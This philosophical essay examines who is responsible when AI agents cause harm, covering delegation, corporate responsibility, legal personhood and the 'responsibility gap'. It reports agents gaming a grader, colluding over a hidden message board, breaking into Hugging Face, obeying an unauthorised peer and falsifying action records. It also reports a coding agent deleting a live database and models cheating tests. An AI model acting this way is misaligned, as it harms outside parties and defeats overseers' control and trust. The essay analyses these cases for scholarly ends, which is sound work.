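The more a delegate's ability exceeds the principal's, the less the principal can check the work or foresee how the delegate will do it. An orchard owner who knows little about pruning can still see which branches are gone, but a patient under anaesthetic can't watch the surgeon and wouldn't know good stitching from bad. People also tend to delegate tasks that are too hard for them, and mistakes in many of those tasks cause serious harm. The principal is therefore less likely to meet the knowledge condition for blame as the possible harm increases.

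The gap matters less where results are easy to check. A child can confirm that a sudoku has been solved correctly without being able to solve it. Legal citations are almost as easy to check, which is why two New York lawyers got little sympathy in 2023 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT itself whether the cases were real. A judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The lawyers could have looked the cases up, whereas a patient who accepts a bad treatment plan usually lacks the skill to check it.

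Organisations often respond by appointing an expert to check the system's work. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, predicts that such checks will weaken over time. As AI systems produce work faster, managers will raise quotas, and checkers will have time to see only whether each item looks right. They will relax further as the work looks more professional. Sarma presents no new data, but earlier research on automation found that operators monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable.

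A principal who can't foresee the delegate's methods may still foresee harm. Suppose the clinic's agent makes 300 edits a day, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly removing a patient. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A manager with those figures cannot say which patient will suffer, or how, but she can be almost certain that somebody will. This is a good reason to agree with *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) that unpredictability alone does not excuse a system's makers and operators. Courts have their own rules about how specific the foresight must be.

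Delegating a task one doesn't fully understand is not always a fault. Airline passengers can reasonably trust a pilot because an authority has tested the pilot, investigators publish what went wrong in earlier crashes, and the pilot is on the plane too. The clinic's manager may have had no comparable reasons to trust the agent. If she relied on the agent's score for completing office tasks, she had evidence of its skill but not of what it does when a shortcut would hurt someone. She could have gathered such evidence by running the agent on last year's waiting list and asking a nurse to read the proposed edits.

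Delegating is a fault, then, when the principal lacks evidence about the delegate's judgement as well as its skill and goes ahead without any way to stop or reverse the work. It resembles Holly Smith's "benighting act", but the manager could have learned what she needed to know by pressing a button, while a principal who lacks the expertise to judge the work can avoid the risk only by delegating less. Delegating less can also harm people. A doctor who reads scans less accurately than an available system, and insists on reading them alone, will miss tumours the system would have found, and her patients would have as good a complaint as the two who lost their referrals.

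Developers can test an agent far more than a clinic can, so they have less excuse for not knowing what it can do. But even specialists are reaching the limits of what they can test. METR, for example, has trouble measuring the longest time horizons.

### Companies as a model

If none of the people involved understood enough to be fully to blame, one option is to hold the system itself responsible. List defends this in principle. An entity is fit to be held responsible, in List's view, if it meets three conditions:

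- It can make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them (moral agency).
- It has the information it needs to assess its options, or reasonable access to it (knowledge).
- It has the control required to choose between them (control).

List bases the argument on companies, which many philosophers and most legal systems already hold responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but no individual was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List thinks holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap. List also warns that the need for a culprit doesn't show that something is responsible, since a hurricane may cause enormous damage for which no human is responsible and still not be to blame.

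List (2019) holds in *Group Responsibility* that a company's decisions are more than its members' decisions added together, and results about voting give this view some support. For example, three directors might agree to release a product if it is safe, legal and affordable, and settle each condition by majority vote.

| Director | Safe? | Legal? | Affordable? | Would release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
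| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases a product that every director thinks it shouldn't release. The decision is the company's in a way that it isn't Ana's, Ben's or Cara's. The three still bear some blame, because they agreed to the voting rule and could have noticed the result.

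List concedes that no such theorem covers AI systems, but thinks the case for treating them as separate agents is at least as strong as it is for companies, because a company consists of people, while an AI system's designers only cause it to exist. He compares designers to parents, who do not normally answer for their adult children. The comparison is too favourable to developers, who, unlike parents, can test a system in many simulated clinics before releasing it, retrain it when it misbehaves and sell copies of it.

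Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison between AI and companies altogether. One difference is that a company can understand a moral complaint because its staff can. List answers that it doesn't matter how an organisation comes to respond to moral reasons as long as it does, so software might do so in another way. This is plausible for understanding a complaint but much less so for punishment, because a fine works on a company by reaching people who mind losing money.

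### Sanctions and stakes

If a court ordered the clinic to delete its agent, thousands of copies of the same model would keep running elsewhere, and there is no evidence that the deleted copy would lose anything it cared about. Retraining the agent might stop the cancellations, but that would be more like a repair than a punishment.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever that serves the principals. A human accomplice may confess in return for a shorter sentence, but a henchman with no personal stake has no reason to take such a deal, so the police lose one of their best ways of reaching the person who gave the orders.

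This objection is stronger against punishing AI systems than against holding them responsible. A dying man may be beyond punishment and still deserve blame for what he did. List also denies that responsibility requires consciousness, and holds that consciousness matters only for whether a system has rights for its own sake. But List's conditions seem to establish only that we can sensibly ask an entity for reasons and argue with it, which is weaker than blameworthiness. Porter and colleagues call this sense of responsibility authorship. Resentment seems to require more, since it is hard to say what a system deserves if nothing can go well or badly for it.

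### Whether optimisation rules out norms

Sarma argues that systems built on optimisation cannot have normative competence. On this view, a system governed by a norm must exempt some boundaries from trade-offs, and it must stop when one is threatened even if continuing would score higher. Training from human feedback combines everything people value into a single number, so the system will give up any value for a large enough gain in another. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Refusals can be outweighed in the same way, which is why a cleverly worded request can get round them. Sarma applies the same argument to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on feedback that an AI system generates from written principles, because the principles still become part of the score.

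The argument moves too quickly from how developers train a system to how the system works afterwards. A deployed language model calculates likely next words from weights fixed in training, rather than looking up a score for each possible answer. Those weights may or may not contain something that works like a firm boundary. Natural selection also rewarded only one thing, reproductive success, yet it produced people who make great sacrifices to keep their promises.

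A machine can stop because it has detected a mismatch, without comparing any rewards. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected when its airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. This counts against Sarma's example of an autopilot with contradictory instruments, which keeps optimising towards a meaningless solution where a human pilot would sense that something is wrong and stop. Sarma could fairly reply that the engineers had foreseen inconsistent airspeed readings, and that norms have to cover cases nobody foresaw.

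Sarma also applies different standards of proof to machines and people. Sarma counts a model's giving way under pressure as evidence that it never had a boundary, but says that an overworked doctor who gives way has the capacity and is temporarily failing to use it. Since Sarma holds that no outside observation can prove the capacity is present, good behaviour by a machine could never count in its favour.

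The record of good behaviour has some value as evidence. In Vaid's trials, Claude Opus 5.5 always reported the faulty test, while GPT-4.1 usually cheated once it had seen a cheat accepted. Developers used optimisation to train both models, so optimisation can't explain the difference. A larger temptation might have led Opus 5.5 to cheat, but it might also lead most people who have never stolen anything to steal.

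Models have been able to state and apply legal rules for some time. *Law-Following AI* cites results from GPT-4, released in 2023, which outscored most human candidates on the American bar exam. On a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82% of the time, although the models in that study recalled the rules only 59% of the time. Current models are far more capable, and their remaining weakness is in acting on the rules they can state. They differ so much in this that a general verdict on "AI systems" is of little use to a clinic choosing one.

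### Personhood, or duties without it

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, which would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Supporters quoted by List compared this status to a company's. They said a robot could carry its own insurance and pay for the harm it did, but did not suggest that it could marry or claim human rights. Critics called the idea premature. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines.

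List replies to Sharkey that making a company a legal person does not excuse its directors, and that people would still answer for an AI system according to their part in operating, authorising or designing it. That is true of directors who did something wrong, but shareholders usually lose no more than they invested. If a developer put £10,000 into an electronic person that then caused £1 million of damage, the victims could be £990,000 short. List would prevent this by requiring assets or insurance. But if a human has to pay for the insurance anyway, the victims gain little from making the robot the policyholder. In 2020 the European Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

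List would also allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if they are fit to be held responsible or if a human representative takes full responsibility for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check quality. For a clinic, a named representative is more practical, provided that person has the authority to switch the agent off.

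O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity can have legal duties without being a legal person. The law already gives rights to some who have few or no duties, such as small children, and they see no reason why it couldn't do the reverse. They would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. Critics reply that an AI agent is a tool, and that after a stabbing we blame the attacker, not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

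Their proposal undercuts Porter and colleagues' argument that AI systems have no legal duties because they are not legal persons. It also deals with the problem that many criminal offences require a guilty state of mind. A court could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, behaviour and written reasoning, much as it infers a company's. Or legislators could define the agent's duty by the act alone, so that an agent selling goods would break the rule whenever it made a false statement to get a customer's money.

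Nobody can enforce the agent's legal duty against the software itself. O'Keefe and colleagues intend the pressure to fall on people, who would have to ensure that their agents follow the law and, in settings such as government, prove it before deployment. The agent's duty thus serves as a standard for judging the agent's developer and deployer. If it would have been illegal for a clerk to cancel the two referrals, the clinic could not defend itself by saying that an agent cancelled them. The proposal offers the patients less if the cancellations were cruel but legal, since an agent can obey every statute and still lack normative competence.

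On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) sums up the speech in its headline as "machines are instruments, not persons". *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the Pope on a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" uses of AI.

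Carro and Lagnado's last study gives some tentative support to the Pope's warning, since participants blamed the user less when the story split the AI system into two parts. A new legal person would be one more party to blame. The Pope and O'Keefe and colleagues disagree less than their language suggests, since both want people to answer for what AI agents do. Giving software legal duties need not hide human responsibility if every breach is traced to a developer or deployer.

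A compensation fund could cover harm done by an agent when nobody is left to answer for it, for example when the agent keeps running on prepaid servers after the company that owned it has closed. Personhood for agents is most tempting in such cases, but motor insurance handles a similar problem without it. In many countries, insured drivers pay into a fund that compensates the victims of drivers who have no insurance or cannot be found.

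## A real case: AI agents that attacked another company during a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Like the hypothetical clinic's agent, they had a goal that sounded harmless and chose how to pursue it themselves. They left a long record of their written reasoning.

OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and another research group, Redwood Research, give a second account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated at OpenAI's request and within an agreed scope.

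### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to break into the program and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that the intended route does not work for 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

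On 8 July, an agent stuck on such a task found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers through previously unknown security flaws. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites a Hugging Face statement that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Agents later also took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

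### What OpenAI wanted

OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do so it could decide what safeguards they needed before release. An honest failure would help with that decision, but a faked success would be worse than no result. The clinic's manager never stated the most important condition, but OpenAI did. In its instructions, it told the agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

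Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. They spent most of the following days trying to make these answers look legitimate. Some had read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that the grader would check how they had got the code. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the code, and OpenAI notes that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

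OpenAI wanted an honest measurement, its grader rewarded a correct code, and the agents tried to satisfy a stricter grader that did not exist. Some also took on the goal of helping the other agents, which no human had given them. A few knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

OpenAI accepts that training may have contributed to the attack. During a training run that helped produce the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. Neither Hugging Face nor its customers could have influenced that training.

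### Whose act it was

No published account identifies a human who ordered the attack, and OpenAI says the agents took actions "that no human directed". On Garcia-Godinez's account, the agents could not have been acting as OpenAI's proxies, because OpenAI had no right to break into Hugging Face and so had none to pass on. But OpenAI started the agents, supplied their computers and chose to run them without the safeguards it uses for customers. Under Feinberg's test, the attack would be attributable to OpenAI to the extent that the company could have predicted it.

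The agents did give orders to one another. One agent, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that one agent.

In another episode, an agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test program. A second agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code, although the second had no authority to approve it. Human employees also obey colleagues who only sound in charge. But OpenAI had trained its agents to work together on some tasks, and it believes their unauthorised communication came from this training.

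### The agents' recorded reasons

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. They had an AI model label every reason it found, and most agents had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn how the scorer worked, or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
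| Obtain shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When the model picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, and Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because an agent would have learned something about both the scorer and the solutions from a record of someone else's successful attempt.

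On either account, the agents intended the break-in. If OpenAI had handed over the scorer's code, an agent that wanted only that code would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. By Ward and colleagues' test, access to Hugging Face's private data was therefore an intended means, while harm to the company and its customers was a side effect. That distinction helps the agents less than it helped the agent at the clinic, because entering someone else's systems without permission is wrong regardless of the harm that follows.

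All of this relies on the agents' written reasoning, which is fairly good evidence here. The agents wrote it as they worked, and much of it was incriminating. They tried hard to falsify the records of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Their behaviour also sometimes matched what they wrote. For example, the agent that gave so many assignments had hoped to find a link between Hugging Face's servers and the test, and it seems to have lost interest when the agents it sent found none.

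The counts are less reliable. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Many agents also had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. There is strong evidence that interest in the scorer was common, but the figure of 97 could easily be far off.

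### Knowledge without restraint

The agents found several previously unknown security flaws, divided the work and invented a system of signatures to stop agents from impersonating one another. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have.

Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

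At least one agent declined because it judged the activity malicious, and OpenAI quotes others that refused. These refusals show that restraint was still possible after the training, and they suggest that the agents met Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for acting on reasons.

The reasons the agents responded to are harder to fit into an understandable pattern. One agent proposed politely emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and sought the others' consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access. Judging by its name, the objecting agent had itself found the Hugging Face login details and the first way into the company's systems. It is puzzling that an agent would help break into a company's systems but object on principle to asking for access. The agents may have learned to avoid certain well-known kinds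 of wrongdoing without learning what makes them wrong, but neither investigation tested this.

No agent told a human, though a search of the records found between three and six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others could see no way to do it. Unlike a student nurse who found colleagues stealing drugs, these agents apparently had no obvious person to tell, but they also did not look for one.

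OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. The agents' restraint therefore depended heavily on conditions that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI had a reason to remove some protections, because a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about its ability to attack. Removing them was also a reason to watch the test more closely, but OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

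### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

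California makes two legal claims. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. This claim includes the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state's Attorney General argues that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

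Both claims concern what OpenAI knew, did and told the public, so neither requires the agents to have had a guilty mind. In its complaint, California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It describes the models as deceptive and adversarial only to show what OpenAI already knew about them. Evidence that the agents acted deliberately could therefore help California by showing how dangerous the models were to test.

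There is substantial evidence that OpenAI had warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and also saw forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed some gaps and the tests resumed within days, but OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some signals should have led to an earlier response.

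As in the ferry disaster that List discusses, the organisation may be more at fault than any one person in it. The people who restarted the tests may not have known enough to deserve much blame, but the company had the information, or at least reasonable access to it, so it met List's knowledge condition.

Agents that cheat, communicate secretly and reach the internet could plainly cause trouble for outsiders, even if nobody had predicted that hundreds of them would attack one company together. OpenAI can still say that the scale of the attack was new. In its technical report, which CyberScoop quotes, it calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization".

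California and OpenAI also differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI published an account saying that its own security alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it then notified Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI learned of the attack days after it had ended.

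OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The objection about being singled out is reasonable as a point about fairness, but it is a weak answer to the claim that the harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI had more reason to expect the problem if every major lab knew about it. OpenAI might still use common practice to show that its precautions were normal, but California also accuses it of breaking its own internal policies.

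California is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), so the orders and the profits probably matter more. The total could be much larger if the court counted misled customers instead. No later filing appears to have become public by early December 2026.

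### The deleted database at PocketOS

A smaller incident in April 2026 separated the four notions differently. PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, a commercial product, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

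The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it found login details that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access key that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. Nobody at PocketOS knew that the key also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and nine seconds later the live data was gone. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

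Preferences hardly diverged here, because nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent was pursuing a score or serving anyone else. The action clearly diverged from the request, since nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent did intend to delete the volume, but it later wrote that it had assumed only the test copy would be affected. If so, it did not intend to destroy the live data, even obliquely, and was like Louis, who ran over his uncle without knowing who he was. The largest gap was in competence, because the agent could find a key and write a working command, but it did not know what the command would destroy and did not stop to ask.

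That verdict on the agent's intention depends on its own explanation. When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than the reasoning from the Hugging Face attack because the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question. A language model can produce a convincing apology whether or not it describes what happened. The agent also quoted a rule about destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Applying that rule to a database was sensible, but the agent did so only after deleting the data.

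Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed and Railway for accepting the deletion without asking for confirmation. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway already offered keys with narrower permissions, but its process for creating keys did not make that option obvious. Its website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the route the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since closed that gap and recovered the data. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

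Crane also lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agents ignored instructions, including one in December 2025 after which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. These cases make it harder for Cursor to call the deletion a surprise. A customer who knew about them might also have taken them as a warning, though Crane does not say when he learned of them. Railway knew how much the key could do, and PocketOS was in a position to know where it was stored. Each could have prevented the loss without the other's information. Railway could have done so by applying its 48-hour delay to every deletion.

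## The argument that no one is responsible, premise by premise

Railway and PocketOS could each have prevented the loss of the database, so there are people to criticise. Some philosophers worry about harder cases, in which everybody takes reasonable care and an AI system still does serious harm. They say these cases leave a "responsibility gap", meaning that someone ought to be responsible for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

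Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised the problem for machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Their arguments differ in detail but share four premises:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge of what would happen.
2. No human has enough control over what a learning system does, or enough knowledge of it.
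3. The system is not a moral agent, so it does not deserve blame either.
4. Someone ought to be responsible for the harm.

If the first three are true, nobody deserves blame. The fourth turns this from a fact about an accident into a moral problem.

A gap in this sense requires more than having no one to punish. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of an accident caused by someone who is now dead. But if that person was a speeding driver, he met the conditions for blame, and his death only prevents anyone from acting on it.

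### The lift and the drone

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. Operators can learn from a manual how a machine will behave, and this gives them control over it. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that tracks the traffic in an office tower and adjusts its own settings to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting at considerable cost. The building's owner never told the lift to leave him there. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its settings since leaving the factory. The lift learns by trial and error, so its designers have to tolerate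 some errors for it to improve.

Sparrow's example is a military drone that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The drone understands the situation and has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all. The programmers may have disclosed the risk, in which case the people who sent the drone accepted it. The programmers also built the drone to make choices they could not predict. The commanding officer's orders influenced the drone but did not determine its target. The drone itself cannot suffer, so nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.

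Matthias thinks society cannot manage without learning machines and must therefore change its moral and legal practices to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because the only way to fill the gap would be to punish officers for decisions they did not control.

Unlike the lift, most of the language models behind today's AI agents stop learning once the developer releases them, so a developer can test the same model that customers will use. Agents are still hard to predict because their goals are vague, their tasks are long, and they react to whatever they come across, as Vaid's agents did when they copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Matthias foresaw part of this when he argued that designers lose influence over a machine as its surroundings gain influence.

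### Control over a harm and control over a risk

The first premise sounds like common sense, but it doesn't specify what a person must control. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road. He is still to blame, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this "tracing" because they trace his blame for the crash back to an earlier choice that he did control. Blame for acting in ignorance can similarly be traced to what Holly Smith calls a "benighting act", an earlier choice that left the person ignorant.

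Tracing only works if the person could have foreseen roughly what the earlier choice would lead to. The philosopher Manuel Vargas imagined a middle manager called Jeff, who is rude to the employees he lays off. Jeff is rude because at fifteen he decided to become more like the popular boys at school, who were jerks. He couldn't have foreseen the layoffs then, so tracing his fault back to that decision seems wrong, yet most people still blame him for his rudeness.

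Tracing also depends on how specifically the principal must have foreseen the harm. The clinic's manager might have foreseen that an agent would "make mistakes with the list" without foreseeing that it would remove the patients who had waited longest. If it is enough to foresee that "something might go wrong", everyone who delegates anything is to blame for whatever follows, but hardly anyone is ever to blame for a delegate's choices if they must have foreseen the exact harm. A sensible standard lies in between, perhaps at the level of detail the principal would have needed to choose a precaution. A manager who knew only that agents "make mistakes" could not tell what to check, but one who knew that they sometimes delete records to meet targets could have required approval for deletions.

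Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defends another way out. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, and gives a strict definition of it. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order that the commander could give such that, in all relevantly similar situations,

- the outcome would occur if the commander gave the order, and
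- the outcome would not occur if the commander did not give it.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She controls whether there is an armed machine choosing targets in the region, but not whether it bombs a particular truck, because in similar situations it might pick another truck or none. Himmelreich calls the presence of such a machine a "probabilistic outcome" and argues that control over it is the kind that responsibility requires.

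To support this, he imagines a killer with two victims and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer starts the machine and the first victim dies. The killer had no control over which of them would die, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

The comparison helps Himmelreich less than it seems to, because the killer's machine was certain to kill someone, while the commander's patrol might have ended without a wrongful death. As the chance of harm shrinks, starting the machine looks more like driving to work, which also puts strangers at some risk. Himmelreich allows for this with another case, in which a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander has to answer for taking the risk and may owe the families an apology, but she deserves blame only if the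 decision was reckless or negligent.

So taking a risk is enough to make someone answerable, and they are to blame if the risk was unjustified. If the first premise means that blame requires control over the exact harm, it is false, because the drunk driver and the killer are to blame without having had that control. If it means only that blame requires control over the risk, it is plausible, but the second premise is then usually false, because the people who deploy a learning system control whether it runs and what it can reach.

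Matthias anticipated part of this reply. In a footnote, he says that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, the figure doesn't guarantee against errors and so is no use for deciding who is responsible. But as with the error rate of the clinic's agent, the owner can foresee how many people the lift is likely to strand, even though Matthias is right that the figure doesn't identify them. In another footnote, he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate issue, but it is probably the main one for a stranded passenger.

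Blaming people for the risk they took, rather than the harm that resulted, creates a problem. Suppose two clinics give identical agents identical permissions, and only one agent cancels any referrals. Both managers took the same risk, so they should be equally to blame, but two patients have a grievance against only one of them. Philosophers call this problem "moral luck", and it is much older than AI. For example, drivers who look at their phones are treated more leniently if they hit nobody.

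A person can also control a risk without knowing about it. A commander who had every reason to believe that the weapon could recognise a surrender would be like the host who served walnuts to a guest with an undisclosed allergy. If there are real gaps in responsibility, they are more likely to come from a lack of knowledge than from a lack of control.

### Supervisors, instruments and human goals

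Several philosophers reject the second premise because they think it exaggerates how independent these systems are. Sven Nyholm compares a robot to a child who helps an adult rob a bank. The child may hold the gun and do most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he planned the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary. Similarly, a self-driving car or a military robot pursues goals that people gave it, under the authority of people who can stop or update it. To find out who is responsible, Nyholm would ask who can start and stop the system, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works.

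Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that people supervise these systems but denies that they collaborate with them, because he thinks current AI lacks the abilities that collaboration requires. He suggests a simpler comparison with people who use animals as instruments. A farmer who sends a dog to move sheep across a busy road is responsible for the danger to drivers, and we don't need to think of the dog as a collaborator to say so.

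Both accounts identify the people whose conduct needs examining, but they don't show that those people deserve blame. If a placid dog that has never hurt anyone suddenly bites a child, the owner was in charge but may have had no reason to expect the bite. Nyholm also concedes that a real responsibility gap could open if people lost control of a system and could no longer stop or correct it.

The Hugging Face attack nearly fits that description. OpenAI could have switched its agents off at any time, but without its usual monitoring it did not know what they were doing. A supervisor who can watch but doesn't has failed in a duty, which is a familiar ground for blame. A supervisor watching the nine-second deletion at PocketOS would have had no time to react, so they would be harder to blame.

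In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that the responsibility gap appears only when people describe AI systems without mentioning the human goals behind them. An animal's goals, such as survival, come from its biology. An AI system may set itself smaller goals along the way, but its main goals come from its designers. Popa's example is an app that monitors users' mental health and, when it is unsure, overestimates the risk that they will harm themselves. It errs in that direction because its designers wanted people to seek help, and its calculations alone don't explain this. If the app wrongly decides that someone has recovered, Popa would look for responsibility among the designers and programmers, and perhaps among the doctors who thought the app suitable for that patient.

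Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and then injures a small child. Popa replies that the designers wanted the robot to entertain children but also had a duty not to endanger them, and should have tested for both. This is good advice for the next version of the robot, but it justifies blaming the designers for the first injury only if they could have foreseen that the robot might start to gallop, which Matthias doubts.

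More recent evidence also complicates the claim that a system's main goals are human ones. No human asked the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested to put a grader's preferences first, or the agents in the Hugging Face attack to help one another. People did design the training that produced these goals, as Popa could reply, but helping to cause the goals does not by itself make those people blameworthy.

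### Between a tool and a moral agent

Most philosophers who write about the gap accept the argument's third premise, that the system is not a moral agent. The exceptions, like List, think a suitable system could be fit to be held responsible.

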